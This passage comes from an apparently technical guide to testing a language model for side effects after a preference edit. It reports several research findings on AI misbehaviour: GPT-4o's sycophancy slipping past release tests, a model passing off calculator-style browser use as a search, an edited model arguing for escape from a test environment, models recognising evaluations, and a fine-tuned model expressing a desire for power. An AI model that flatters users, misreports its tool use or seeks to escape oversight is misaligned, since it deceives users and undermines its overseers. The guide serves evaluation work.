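Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real change) at 80%. For a rise from 3% to 5%, the bracket is 0.0291 + 0.0475 = 0.0766 and the denominator is 0.02², or 0.0004. The test therefore needs 7.84 × 0.0766 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 answers from each model. With 200 answers from each, it would catch the rise only about one time in six. A department that considers a miss worse than a false alarm could use 90% power, which takes about 2,000 answers from each model.

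The formula also helps to judge the drop in utility maximisation after the assembly edit, from 36.6% to 30.0% on an unstated number of questions. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% power would take about 800 independent questions. With 100, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points either way, so we could conclude very little from the drop.

Answers are rarely independent. Six wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so 180 answers to 30 questions carry less information than 180 answers to 180 questions. In Kaplan's data, this dependence multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the 1,500 answers needed to as many as 4,500. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one and the variance therefore nine times as large.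 The remedy is to estimate error bars by resampling whole questions or passages, with all their answers. Dependence also limits what a small test can show, however often a team repeats it. Kaplan notes that a widely used test of broad misalignment has eight questions, and so only eight independent units.

Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed to detect a change. Some questions are more likely than others to draw a refusal from any model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared variation. By Miller's formula, this pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. An edited model should resemble its original more closely than two unrelated models resemble each other, so the reduction may be larger.

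A team that checks many things will also get false alarms. If nothing has changed and the team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent side effect is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts for this across every comparison, including those the team might prefer to leave out of the report. It also does the power calculation and resamples whole groups.

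### Stating what a null result leaves open

"No significant change" can mean that the edit did nothing, or that the test was too weak to detect a change. Kaplan separates the two by reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval for the drift. For Qwen with reasoning on and 75% harmful data, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the test rules out a drift of more than about 3 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, it ran from −8.6 to +4.2. Neither drift was statistically distinguishable from zero, but Llama could have lost 8 points of alignment without the test detecting it.

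This matters for the assembly edit, which used the same Llama model. Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions could reliably detect a drift in Llama only if it was at least 8 to 11 points. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so lowering that threshold from 10.8 points to 5 would take about 4.7 times as many questions, or 140. The harmful-request test, with its 35 single questions, could miss a change of nearly 20 points in Llama. A team that ran Kaplan's tests unchanged on the edited Llama and found no side effects could rule out only large shifts.

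If a behaviour never appears in a sample of n answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For instance, if none of 1,500 answers contains a threat, the model might still make one in every 500 answers.

### Changes nobody thought to test

All of this assumes that someone has written a question about the behaviour that changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes a search that doesn't need such questions. The original and edited models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic, in free text. For each group, a strong language model reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how the two differ. A second, cheaper model tests the hypothesis on new prompts. It receives the hypothesis and one answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well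 the answer fits the description of the original model.

A hypothesis is kept only if these scores separate the two models better than chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The measure of separation is the probability that an answer from the original model scores higher than one from the edited model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The whole process costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

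The researchers tested the method by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction to play a character, and repeated this for 36 characters. The search identified the character from unrelated prompts in every run. On average, the character was detectable in 65% of the prompt groups, but this fell to 46% for a supporter of gun rights and 38% for an opponent of immigration. A team looking for spillover from a political edit should therefore include many political and moral prompts.

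The knowledge-editing test made ten edits to single facts in Llama 3 8B, which raised accuracy on those facts from 36% to 98%. An average of 41 of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about character and opinions survived, as did 37 of 50 from sentence-completion prompts. Besides drifting toward Albanian and Soviet politics, the edited model often turned ordinary statements into psychological assessments with rating scales and diagnoses. The researchers suspect that it picked this up from the question format of the edit prompts.

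The changes in values were subtler. According to one surviving hypothesis, the edited model treats confinement in a test environment as imprisonment and argues more often for escape. This hypothesis separated the models with a probability of only 0.58 on prompts about that subject, and at chance level on the others. The number of findings also depends on the judge. Across the three sets of prompts, an average of about 29 hypotheses per set survived with the main judge and 14 with another. The results are better treated as leads for a targeted test than as measurements. A team should also run the same search on two samples of the original model and on the control, to see how many differences turn up without the edit.

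*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language-model method of this general kind did about as well as one that analyses the models' internal features, so evaluators can do much of this work without access to a model's weights.

### Two changes that got past OpenAI's tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard test results generally looked good and that, in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April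 and began a full rollback three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a change that affected one user in a thousand would have reached half a million people.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it was likely to favour the same trait that training had strengthened. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial also looked at users' ratings and preferences. The same problem applies to preference edits, so a team that trains a model on simulated citizens' votes shouldn't rely on simulated citizens to judge the result. OpenAI also found that several changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem together, so the model to test is the final one, with every change included. OpenAI has since said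 that it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

In the second case, OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, as the company describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the word was still so rare that nobody was alarmed. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward usually scored an answer higher if it mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as ChatGPT did otherwise.

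OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and adds that reusing the model's own outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. It doesn't report a control run without the reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. In a preference edit, a view trained under one system prompt, such as "answer as the citizen assembly would", may also appear outside it, so the team should test the model with other prompts and with none.

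### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now also looks for unforeseen changes by replaying real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company removes the last answer from recent conversations, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the results for misconduct. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across this and earlier models, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 15.

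In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the method revealed that the model had a habit of using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this as a search, which nobody had been looking for. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of them as evaluations, about the same as for real traffic, compared with nearly 100% for traditional test sets. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

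Someone who edits an open model can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models and predicted the rates of bad behaviour in real use to within a factor of about three on average. Errors of that size matter less when a team replays the same conversations with the original and the edited model, since both runs share any unrepresentative features of the data. WildChat is a much weaker guide for agents, models that use tools over many steps. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misconduct most connected with such work than for other kinds.

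## Checking values that the edit did not target

A model has preferences on far more subjects than anyone can test, so a team has to choose which ones to check. Values close to the target are the obvious place to start, but several studies have also found changes in subjects that seem unrelated to the training.

### Values close to the target

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained 15 values into models, one at a time. Most were desirable or neutral, such as empathy, justice, creativity and privacy, but they included deception and violence to see how these would affect safety. Their data came from four public collections of preference pairs, in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a small Mistral model to list the values that each answer expressed. For justice, for example, they kept the pairs in which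 only one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred, even if it was originally labelled as rejected. They then trained on each value's pairs with DPO.

They applied this to eight versions of three open models. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 13B at three stages (pretrained, after a first round of instruction training, and as finished assistants) and Mistral Nemo 12B at the first and last of these stages. The resulting 120 models answered 6,360 prompts about 212 political issues, and the same Mistral model listed the values in the answers.

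Related values appeared alongside the targets. Models pushed toward creativity also expressed innovation, those pushed toward justice expressed fairness, and those pushed toward honesty expressed respect and transparency. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, and one model both selected the training data and counted the results. If that model tends to label the same passages as both just and fair, this alone would produce the link. Other values seem to be defaults that appear with most targets. In the models with instruction training, "understanding" is among the five most frequent values for 11 of the 15 targets, so it is weak evidence of a link to any one of them. Innovation is better evidence because it is in the top five only for creativity and curiosity.

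These results come from models that were trained to express the value and also given a system prompt telling them to express it. In the finished Llama, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers originally, 4.3% after training alone, 16.2% with the prompt alone and 21.5% with both. So most of the effect in finished models came from the prompt, and most of the companion values probably did too. In pretrained models, the prompt alone did almost nothing, while training raised the rate to between 5% and 11%. A team that edits a finished model's weights without adding a prompt may see less drift of this kind than the paper's main results suggest.

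Arora and colleagues also found changes in tone and in refusals when they combined the training with the prompt. They used another model to check for 14 humanlike behaviors. On average across the models, pushing toward any of the 15 values increased empathetic language and validation of the user, even for legality, which has no obvious connection with warmth. The finished Mistral model claimed to have a physical body when pushed toward humor. A team that tracked only opinions would miss the increase in validation, which is close to the sycophancy that got past OpenAI's tests.

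On 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, empathy, honesty, legality and privacy made the models refuse more often, while deception and violence made them refuse less often. Creativity reduced refusals more than deception or violence. Arora and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that a creative answer usually does what the user asked, so rewarding creativity also rewards compliance.

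Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, varied more. Averaged over the 15 values, they fell by 5.6 for the pretrained Llama and rose by 4.2 for the finished one. A team that checked only maths and knowledge would have missed that the creativity models were more willing to carry out harmful requests.

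Steering has similar effects. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models along directions for the Big Five personality traits, and changing one trait consistently changed others. These side effects persisted after the researchers made the directions geometrically independent.

### Distant values

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, checked for effects much further from the training subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on sets of 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs, with each set covering a single subject. One set contains 200 economics questions answered in dry academic prose from a right-leaning viewpoint, and two others contain left-leaning and balanced answers to the same questions. A smaller set covers practical finance questions, and another contains 50 pieces of workplace advice in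 the style of a human resources consultant concerned with inclusion. The answers are measured and factually defensible, and they pass content moderation.

Graham and colleagues call the range of subjects that move the breadth of the effect. To measure it, GPT-4.1 acts as judge and scores answers on a scale from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The shift on a prompt p in category k is:

$$\Delta_k(p)=\bar s_k(p,\text{edited})-\bar s_k(p,\text{original})$$

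Here s̄ is the average score over several answers to the same prompt. A category's shift is the average of Δ over its prompts, and the category counts toward breadth if its shift differs significantly from zero. The ten main categories include criminal justice, health, the environment, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Eight more cover everyday choices such as food and holidays, and a negative control consists of prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills.

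| Training set | Examples | Mean shift on other subjects | Extreme answers to open questions | Change in GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 | 28% | −0.5 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 | 1% | −0.1 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | −0.05 | 0% | +0.2 |
| Right-leaning practical finance | 62 | −0.14 | 8% | +0.1 |
| Left-leaning practical finance | 62 | +0.13 | 0% | −0.2 |
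| HR advice | 50 | +0.15 | 0% | +0.3 |

The figure for balanced economics is the average of the shifts that Graham and colleagues list for the ten main categories. In their repeated measurements of the two main economics models, the average shifts range from 0.17 to 0.21 in size, so small differences between rows mean little. On new economics questions, the right-leaning model moved by −0.26 and the left-leaning one by +0.24, so the shift on other subjects was at least about four-fifths as large as the intended one. The HR advice had nearly 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics, though it covered hiring, performance reviews and office policy.

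The fourth column comes from eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", each asked 20 times. The original model never gave an extreme answer, but a model trained on 100 short answers about music, written as if by a conservative country fan, did so 51% of the time. Tone mattered as well as content. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the usual ChatGPT style without changing their substance, the rate of extreme answers fell from 28% to 2%, and the average shift on other subjects fell by roughly a third. This fits the persona account, because an unfamiliar voice is further evidence that someone else is speaking.

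The balanced set is the closest match to the citizen assembly edit, which also pulls a left-leaning model toward the middle. After training on it, Graham and colleagues found small but significant rightward shifts in all ten main categories. On 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views, many of them leading, the balanced and right-leaning models both scored 0.28 for extremity (0 means no extreme content), while the original model scored 0.09. Slanted content therefore can't explain the right-leaning model's higher score on that test.

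### How well the result holds up

With Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open Google model, the shifts were +0.09 for left-leaning and −0.04 for right-leaning economics. The balanced set moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning set did, so this measure gives no evidence that right-leaning content had an effect of its own. Graham and colleagues describe the Gemma results as the same pattern at a smaller size, but that is true only of the left-leaning set. In a forced choice between left- and right-coded options, however, the right-leaning model chose the left-coded option 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the balanced model.

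OpinionsQA is a third-party test that doesn't depend on a judge. It contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and Graham and colleagues compared each model's probabilities for the options with the answers of Democrats and Republicans. A positive score means that the model is closer to Democrats. The original GPT-4.1 scored +0.047, the right-leaning economics model +0.008 and the left-leaning one +0.072. The gap between the two economics models was 0.14 on economic inequality and 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns, but only 0.11 on a 2017 gun survey. There was almost no gap on trust in science or on automation. A developer who edits a model's economic views can't assume that its views on a less related subject, such as guns, will stay the same.

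Mixing in ordinary data helped only partly. Graham and colleagues retrained both economics models on the 200 economics answers plus 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories, while the right-leaning model did so in only two, the environment and science. Graham and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's leftward lean makes a rightward change easier to dilute.

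Maths accuracy on GSM8K stayed within one point of the original 94.6% for every model except one, which was trained on false and pseudoscientific answers about food safety. That model lost 16.2 points and also pushed back far less against dangerous delusions, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 means full pushback, compared with 0.74 for the original. A related model, trained on accurate food-safety facts in the style of a wellness magazine, kept its maths score, but its pushback score fell to 0.58. A capability test would therefore have flagged only the first model.

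### Previewing the drift with a few examples

Amplification, the study's second measure, is the extra shift that fine-tuning produces beyond what the unedited model shows with five training examples in its prompt. Graham and colleagues drew the five examples at random, told the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics, and averaged over five draws. They recommend this prompting as an easy way to preview the direction of the drift. The averages below, which come from their figures for each category, suggest that it works only on one side.

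| Training set and test | Shift after fine-tuning | Shift with five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning, ten other subjects | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning, ten other subjects | −0.21 | −0.01 |

The preview found about 70% of the drift on other subjects for left-leaning data but almost none for right-leaning data. On criminal justice its result had the wrong sign, showing a shift of +0.07 when fine-tuning produced −0.28. A team that used the preview to approve a rightward edit would have wrongly concluded that the edit was narrow.

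Graham and colleagues also tried the preview on two datasets from other researchers. For a model trained to claim that it is conscious, the average rate across 20 related attitudes was 27.4% with examples in the prompt and 31.5% after fine-tuning, but individual attitudes matched poorly. For example, the fine-tuned model expressed a desire for more power in 51% of answers, compared with 87% for the prompted one. On the insecure code dataset, the preview did not reproduce the broad misalignment seen after fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues expected this because examples in a prompt rarely overcome safety training. A shift in the preview is therefore a good reason to test a subject, but a subject that shows no shift may still need testing.

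### Scoring every edit on every value

*Side Effects of Character Training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests for side effects more systematically, using 11 copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to have a particular character, such as loving, sarcastic, mathematical or sycophantic. Each character has a constitution, a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements that describe it. The researchers scored every copy on all 11 constitutions, which gives 11 measurements of the intended change and 110 of possible side effects.

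The scores come from EigenBench, a method that Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, designed for traits with no agreed right answer. Two models respond to the same scenario without seeing the constitution. A third, which doesn't know who wrote which response, comments on each in the light of the constitution and then picks one or declares a tie. It does this again with the responses in the opposite order, and a contradictory pair of verdicts counts as a tie. From many such comparisons, a statistical model estimates a table T, in which T_ij is the share of its trust that judge i gives to model j. Each model's final score t_j solves the equation:

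$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

Each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. In an invented example with two models, A gives 80% of its trust to its own answers, and B gives 60% of its trust to A's answers. A plain average would give A 70%, but weighting by score gives it 75%, because A's opinion counts more. Chang and colleagues convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a gain of 400 points means ten times the share of trust.

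Training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by 156 points on average. But training on any character other than goodness, even loving, lowered the goodness score, and training on goodness raised it by only 15 points. The likely reason is that earlier training had already made the original Qwen helpful, harmless and honest, so its goodness score had much more room to fall than to rise.

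The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, which corresponds to a little over twice the original's share of trust. The model trained to be misaligned gained only 115. Sarcasm didn't raise the misalignment score when the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's prompt instead. The answers were openly playful, and the judges didn't mistake them for ill will. Even a prompt asking for misalignment raised the goodness score, because the model refused. Prompting the original model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the trained model when checking for side effects.

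The sarcasm result may be unreliable because EigenBench assumes that a model with more of a trait is also a better judge of it, and the researchers doubt that this holds for misalignment. The effect may also depend on the model. *Context Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, fine-tuned the same 11 characters on harmful data. All 11 reduced the rate of severely misaligned answers that followed in Qwen 2.5 7B, but sarcasm greatly increased it in Llama 3.1 8B. Vulnerability to later harmful fine-tuning is a different question, but the result is a good reason for anyone editing Llama to repeat the checks on that model.

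### When the predicted direction is wrong

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples in which the model names its favourite sports team. One copy named teams from coastal US states and the other named teams from the South. Terry predicted in advance that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. He asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9, and reported that the prediction failed.

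Both copies changed, but in similar ways and without a clear political lean. Each copy's answers supported gun rights more than the original's did and also supported abortion. The original gave almost all its probability to a single number on eight of the nine questions, whereas the copies spread theirs widely. Both copies sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original answered 9 with near certainty. When Terry asked the copies to explain such answers, some replies defended them, others contradicted them, and one reply from the coastal copy about abortion was a meaningless sentence about taco ingredients.

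Terry offers two explanations that have nothing to do with sport. The examples may have taught the models to state opinions at all, since the original usually denies having any. The training may also have made the models less coherent, so that the new answers are partly noise. The study has no control trained on equally short answers to neutral questions, which would have helped to separate these effects from a political one. The contrast with Graham and colleagues' music data is suggestive, although the models also differ. The music answers carry tone and attitude, while the name of a team reveals little about the speaker.

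An average could hide most of the change in a model's answers. If a model always answered 5 before an edit and answers 0 or 9 equally often after it, the mean moves by only half a point, even though every answer is now extreme. A team should compare whole distributions of answers, and it should read some of the model's explanations before describing a shift as a change in values.

### Training on value questionnaires

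In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used data more like the assembly's, with a question and a one-character answer. They wrote 594 statements covering 20 human values and asked three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivates them. To weaken one value, they fine-tuned the model to give that value's statements a low rating, such as 1, and to repeat its original ratings for the other 19 values. Their data therefore explicitly trained the model to leave the other values unchanged, which the assembly data does not do.

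The training reliably changed well-defined values, such as being dependable and caring about people in general, but more ambiguous ones, such as personal security, were harder to change. Outside the questionnaire, the training also shifted the models' verdicts on Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, and setting several values at once reduced immoral and power-seeking behaviour in a set of text adventure games. An edit made entirely through ratings can change what a model does, so there is reason to test behaviour as well as opinions.

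Nie and colleagues measure drift in the other values as the average absolute change in their ratings. This prevents a rise in one value from cancelling a fall in another, but an average over 19 values can still hide a large change in one of them. If one value moved by 1.9 points and the rest did not change, the average would be 0.1. Random variation in the ratings also makes the average positive even if the edit had no effect, so it should be reported with a null test. Their control model, trained on its own original ratings, accounts for the effect of the question templates, but it had too little to learn to show the general effects of training.

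### Choosing what to test

For the assembly edit, the most useful step comes before training. If the 373 outcomes include several about guns, the team can leave out the whole topic and test it afterwards, which the original split by question didn't allow. After that, these groups are worth covering:

- Subjects on which supporters of the two parties tend to differ but which the assembly never voted on, such as religion, history, criminal justice and taste in music.
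- Traits on which the unedited model already scores near the top, since these can only get worse.
- Tone in ordinary conversation, including how often the model validates the user.
- Predictions from the data. A language model can supply these, as it did for Ye and colleagues, who required each prediction to be specific enough to test, tied to a feature of the data and distinct from the others.
- A few questions very close to the training data. These should move, and if they don't, the test isn't sensitive enough for its other results to mean anything.

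The team also needs control questions whose answers the edit should not change. Graham and colleagues used 46 prompts about matters such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. On the left-right scale, the answers barely moved after economics training, which suggests that the shifts elsewhere weren't a general effect of fine-tuning. On a scale from scientific to credulous, answers to the same prompts moved by +0.27 for the model trained on accurate facts in a wellness voice and by −0.27 for one trained on plain scientific answers. The prompts aren't about food safety or economics, so the judge was probably scoring the new voice. The team should score the control questions on every scale it uses, because a control that is neutral for one kind of change isn't necessarily neutral for another.

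An edit can change a model's answers to questions that seem neutral. Graham and colleagues asked the economics models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Right-trained models chose right, clockwise and starboard more often than the original model did, and left-trained models chose them less often. The choice between east and west didn't change. The effect seems to come from the words "left" and "right", so a team that used road directions as its negative control could mistake a word association for a fault in its method.

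### What the judge adds

Many of these results depend on another model to judge the answers, and the judge has biases of its own. If it places the political centre too far left, it misplaces the original and edited models by a similar amount, so the measured difference between them can still be accurate. Other biases don't cancel out, such as when a judge distinguishes finely between left-leaning answers but groups right-leaning ones together, which would make an edit look larger in one direction than in the other.

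Tone is harder to control. When Graham and colleagues prompted the unedited model to write as a market-minded economist, its score on economics questions moved by −0.35, further than the −0.23 from fine-tuning in the same comparison. But its views on other subjects were less coherent, and its answers mainly sounded like an academic's, a style the judge had rewarded. Their two scoring schemes for extreme answers agreed 92% of the time, but GPT-4.1 applied both, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Their manual review of the flagged answers is stronger evidence.

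Judges can also read the same standard differently. Chang and colleagues prompted one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to take on 20 historical figures and judge kindness by a single constitution. The judgments varied along a line from secular figures such as Richard Feynman to religious ones such as Pope Francis. Human volunteers disagreed with the models about as much as with one another, which is reassuring, but the comparison didn't cover politics, where disagreement is sharper.

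A team can have two judges from different developers score the answers with the model's identity hidden, and check a sample by hand, ideally with readers from more than one political camp. It can also replace the judges with forced-choice questions, which a simple program can score. For the assembly edit, though, forced choices may overstate the change because they share the format of the training data. If the two methods disagree, the team should report both results and give more weight to the method closer to how people will use the model.

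## Checking that the remaining preferences still fit together

An edit can leave every untargeted preference unchanged and still do damage, because the old preferences may contradict the new one. So a team has to work out how many of the preferences a successful edit should change, then check them as a set.

### One reversal among five outcomes

A hypothetical model ranks five outcomes from A, its favourite, to E, its least favourite. A could be a national carbon tax and E a cut in petrol duty. The five outcomes form ten pairs and ten triads (sets of three). Training then reverses only the model's preference between A and E, so that it prefers E to A.

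The model still prefers A to B and B to E, but it now prefers E to A, which forms a cycle. Replacing B with C or D also gives a cycle. Three of the ten triads are now cyclic, although the edit did exactly what the developer asked.

Removing the cycles without undoing the edit takes at least three further reversals. For each outcome in between, the model has to give up either its preference for A over that outcome or its preference for that outcome over E. No comparison belongs to two of the cycles except the edited one, so each cycle needs a reversal of its own. Four sets of three reversals produce a consistent ranking:

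| New ranking, best first | Untargeted comparisons that reverse | Utility gaps overturned |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E, A | A–B, A–C, A–D | 2.3 |
| B, C, E, A, D | A–B, A–C, D–E | 1.1 |
| B, E, A, C, D | A–B, C–E, D–E | 2.1 |
| E, A, B, C, D | B–E, C–E, D–E | 3.7 |

The same argument works for any number of outcomes. Reversing a pair with k outcomes between them creates k cycles and requires at least k further reversals. Changing only that pair is therefore consistent only if the two outcomes were neighbours in the ranking. Reversing the top and bottom of a list of 100 requires at least 98 other changes.

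### Computing the smallest consistent revision

The table is a small example of a general test. The team holds fixed the comparisons it trained, then searches for the ranking that agrees with all of them and reverses as few of the model's other preferences as possible. Changes needed to reach that ranking are entailed by the edit, and any others are collateral.

Suppose the edited model ranks the options B, D, C, E, A. It has reversed four untargeted comparisons, one more than a consistent ranking required. The extra one is C–D, which doesn't reverse in any row of the table, so it is a side effect. If the model had kept all nine untargeted preferences, it would have no side effects but would be three changes short of a consistent ranking. A team should judge the changes together, because A–D and B–E each appear in the table but never in the same row.

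Counting reversals gives weak and strong preferences equal weight. The last column of the table weights each reversal by the strength of the preference, using invented utilities of 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B, 1.5 for C, 0.4 for D and 0 for E. The revision with the smallest weighted total moves A down and E up until they swap order in the widest gap, between C and D. Moving E to the top would also leave the preferences consistent, but the weighted total would be more than three times as large.

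Checking every ranking becomes impractical beyond about ten outcomes, so larger tests need an optimisation program or an approximate search. The team should also run the search on the unedited model, without any trained comparisons. Any reversals needed there come from contradictions that existed before the edit.

The method doesn't take into account what the outcomes mean. If training makes a model rank a carbon tax of $50 a tonne lower, a sensible model would probably rank a $60 tax lower too, but the smallest revision may leave the $60 tax where it was. The team can add such links by hand as further fixed comparisons, but should do so before seeing the results.

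### Counting cycles

Mazeika and colleagues measured how often each model's preferences formed cycles by sampling random sets of three options. The three comparisons within a set can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate fell as models became more capable, and for the largest it was below 1%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is much smaller, so anyone editing it should measure its rate before the edit.

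Fifty outcomes are a convenient number to test, since reading the model's probabilities for all 1,225 pairs in both option orders takes 2,450 queries and covers all 19,600 triads. But reversing a single pair can make at most 48 of those triads cyclic, or 0.24%, so the overall rate of cycles could stay low even if an edit caused bad inconsistencies. The rate should therefore be calculated separately for triads that contain a trained pair.

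The cycle rate also depends on whether the team counts cycles among single answers or among majority choices. If each answer departs from a fixed ranking with probability p, three single answers form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% at p = 0.1. The assembly edit trained Llama to reproduce the split among six simulated citizens, and a four-to-two split gives p = 1/3. A model that learned such splits exactly would produce cycles in 22% of triads, nearly as often as random choice, even if its majority preferences formed a consistent ranking. The team should therefore count cycles among majority choices.

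Checking only majority choices can miss an edit that weakens a preference without reversing it. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over E 80% of the time, and an edit cuts its choice of A over E from 90% to 50%. There is no cycle, but the three rates are no longer consistent with each other. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure this with a stricter condition, under which the model should choose A over E at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over E, whichever is higher. Here it falls short by 30 percentage points. They average the shortfall over sets of three options and compare it with what noise around a single ranking would produce.

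A model that always picks the option listed first will show no preference cycles if the test always lists the outcomes in the same order, because its choices reproduce that order. If the test shuffles the order for each pair, the same model's choices look random. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes this bias, and the share of pairs on which the model's choice changes is worth reporting next to the cycle rate.

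### Refitting the utility model

The team can also fit a new utility model to the edited model's answers and compare how the old and new utility models rank the outcomes that the edit did not target. They can use the null test to judge how large a difference matters.

The accuracy of the fit is a poor way to detect a local edit. In the five-outcome example, the best single ranking after the edit is still A to E. It correctly predicts nine of the ten comparisons, missing only the one the developer trained. With 50 outcomes, the same edit would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Checking whether the errors cluster around the trained pairs is more informative.

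### Published results for edited models

Few studies measure whether a model's preferences are consistent after preference fine-tuning, and there seems to be no published count of cycles before and after a preference edit. *Utility Engineering* reports neither a cycle rate nor the accuracy of a refitted utility model for the edited Llama. Economists have a standard test of whether someone's purchases could come from maximising a single utility function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), nobody has run it on models trained with the newer objectives that don't assume one consistent ranking.

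The closest evidence comes from testing whether trained preferences survive changes in wording and option order. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers that came from each group, then asked the trained models the questions in five formats. Rewording the instructions made little difference. Labeling the options with letters instead of the numbers used in training weakened the trained preference, slightly after ordinary fine-tuning and much more after most sequences that added DPO or reinforcement learning. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the preference, so that training on one group's answers moved the model toward the other's.

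Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. This is a serious concern for the assembly edit, which trained on single-letter answers. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether each training pair appeared in both orders. If it didn't, some of the rise in agreement could come from a learned preference for certain letters. But order also affected models without this training. In three instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reversing the options gave a different answer from the other formats about half the time.

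How a model acquired a preference also affects how easily instructions can override it. When Liu and colleagues told Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, models that leaned Democratic after both stages of training switched on 14% of questions, compared with 39% for models that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Democratic after the second.

The only related measurement for the assembly edit is utility maximisation, which fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. This is how often the model's open answers match the option its fitted utilities rank highest, so the fall shows, at most, that the two agree a little less often than before. It doesn't show whether the forced choices contain cycles. The starting figure matters more than the fall, because nearly two-thirds of the original model's open answers already differed from its top-ranked option.

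The 90.6% agreement with the assembly's majority doesn't show whether the preferences fit together either. If the 9.4% of disagreements were independent errors around a consistent ranking, about 8.5% of triads would be cyclic. If they came from a slightly different but consistent ranking, there might be no cycles.

### When the target is inconsistent

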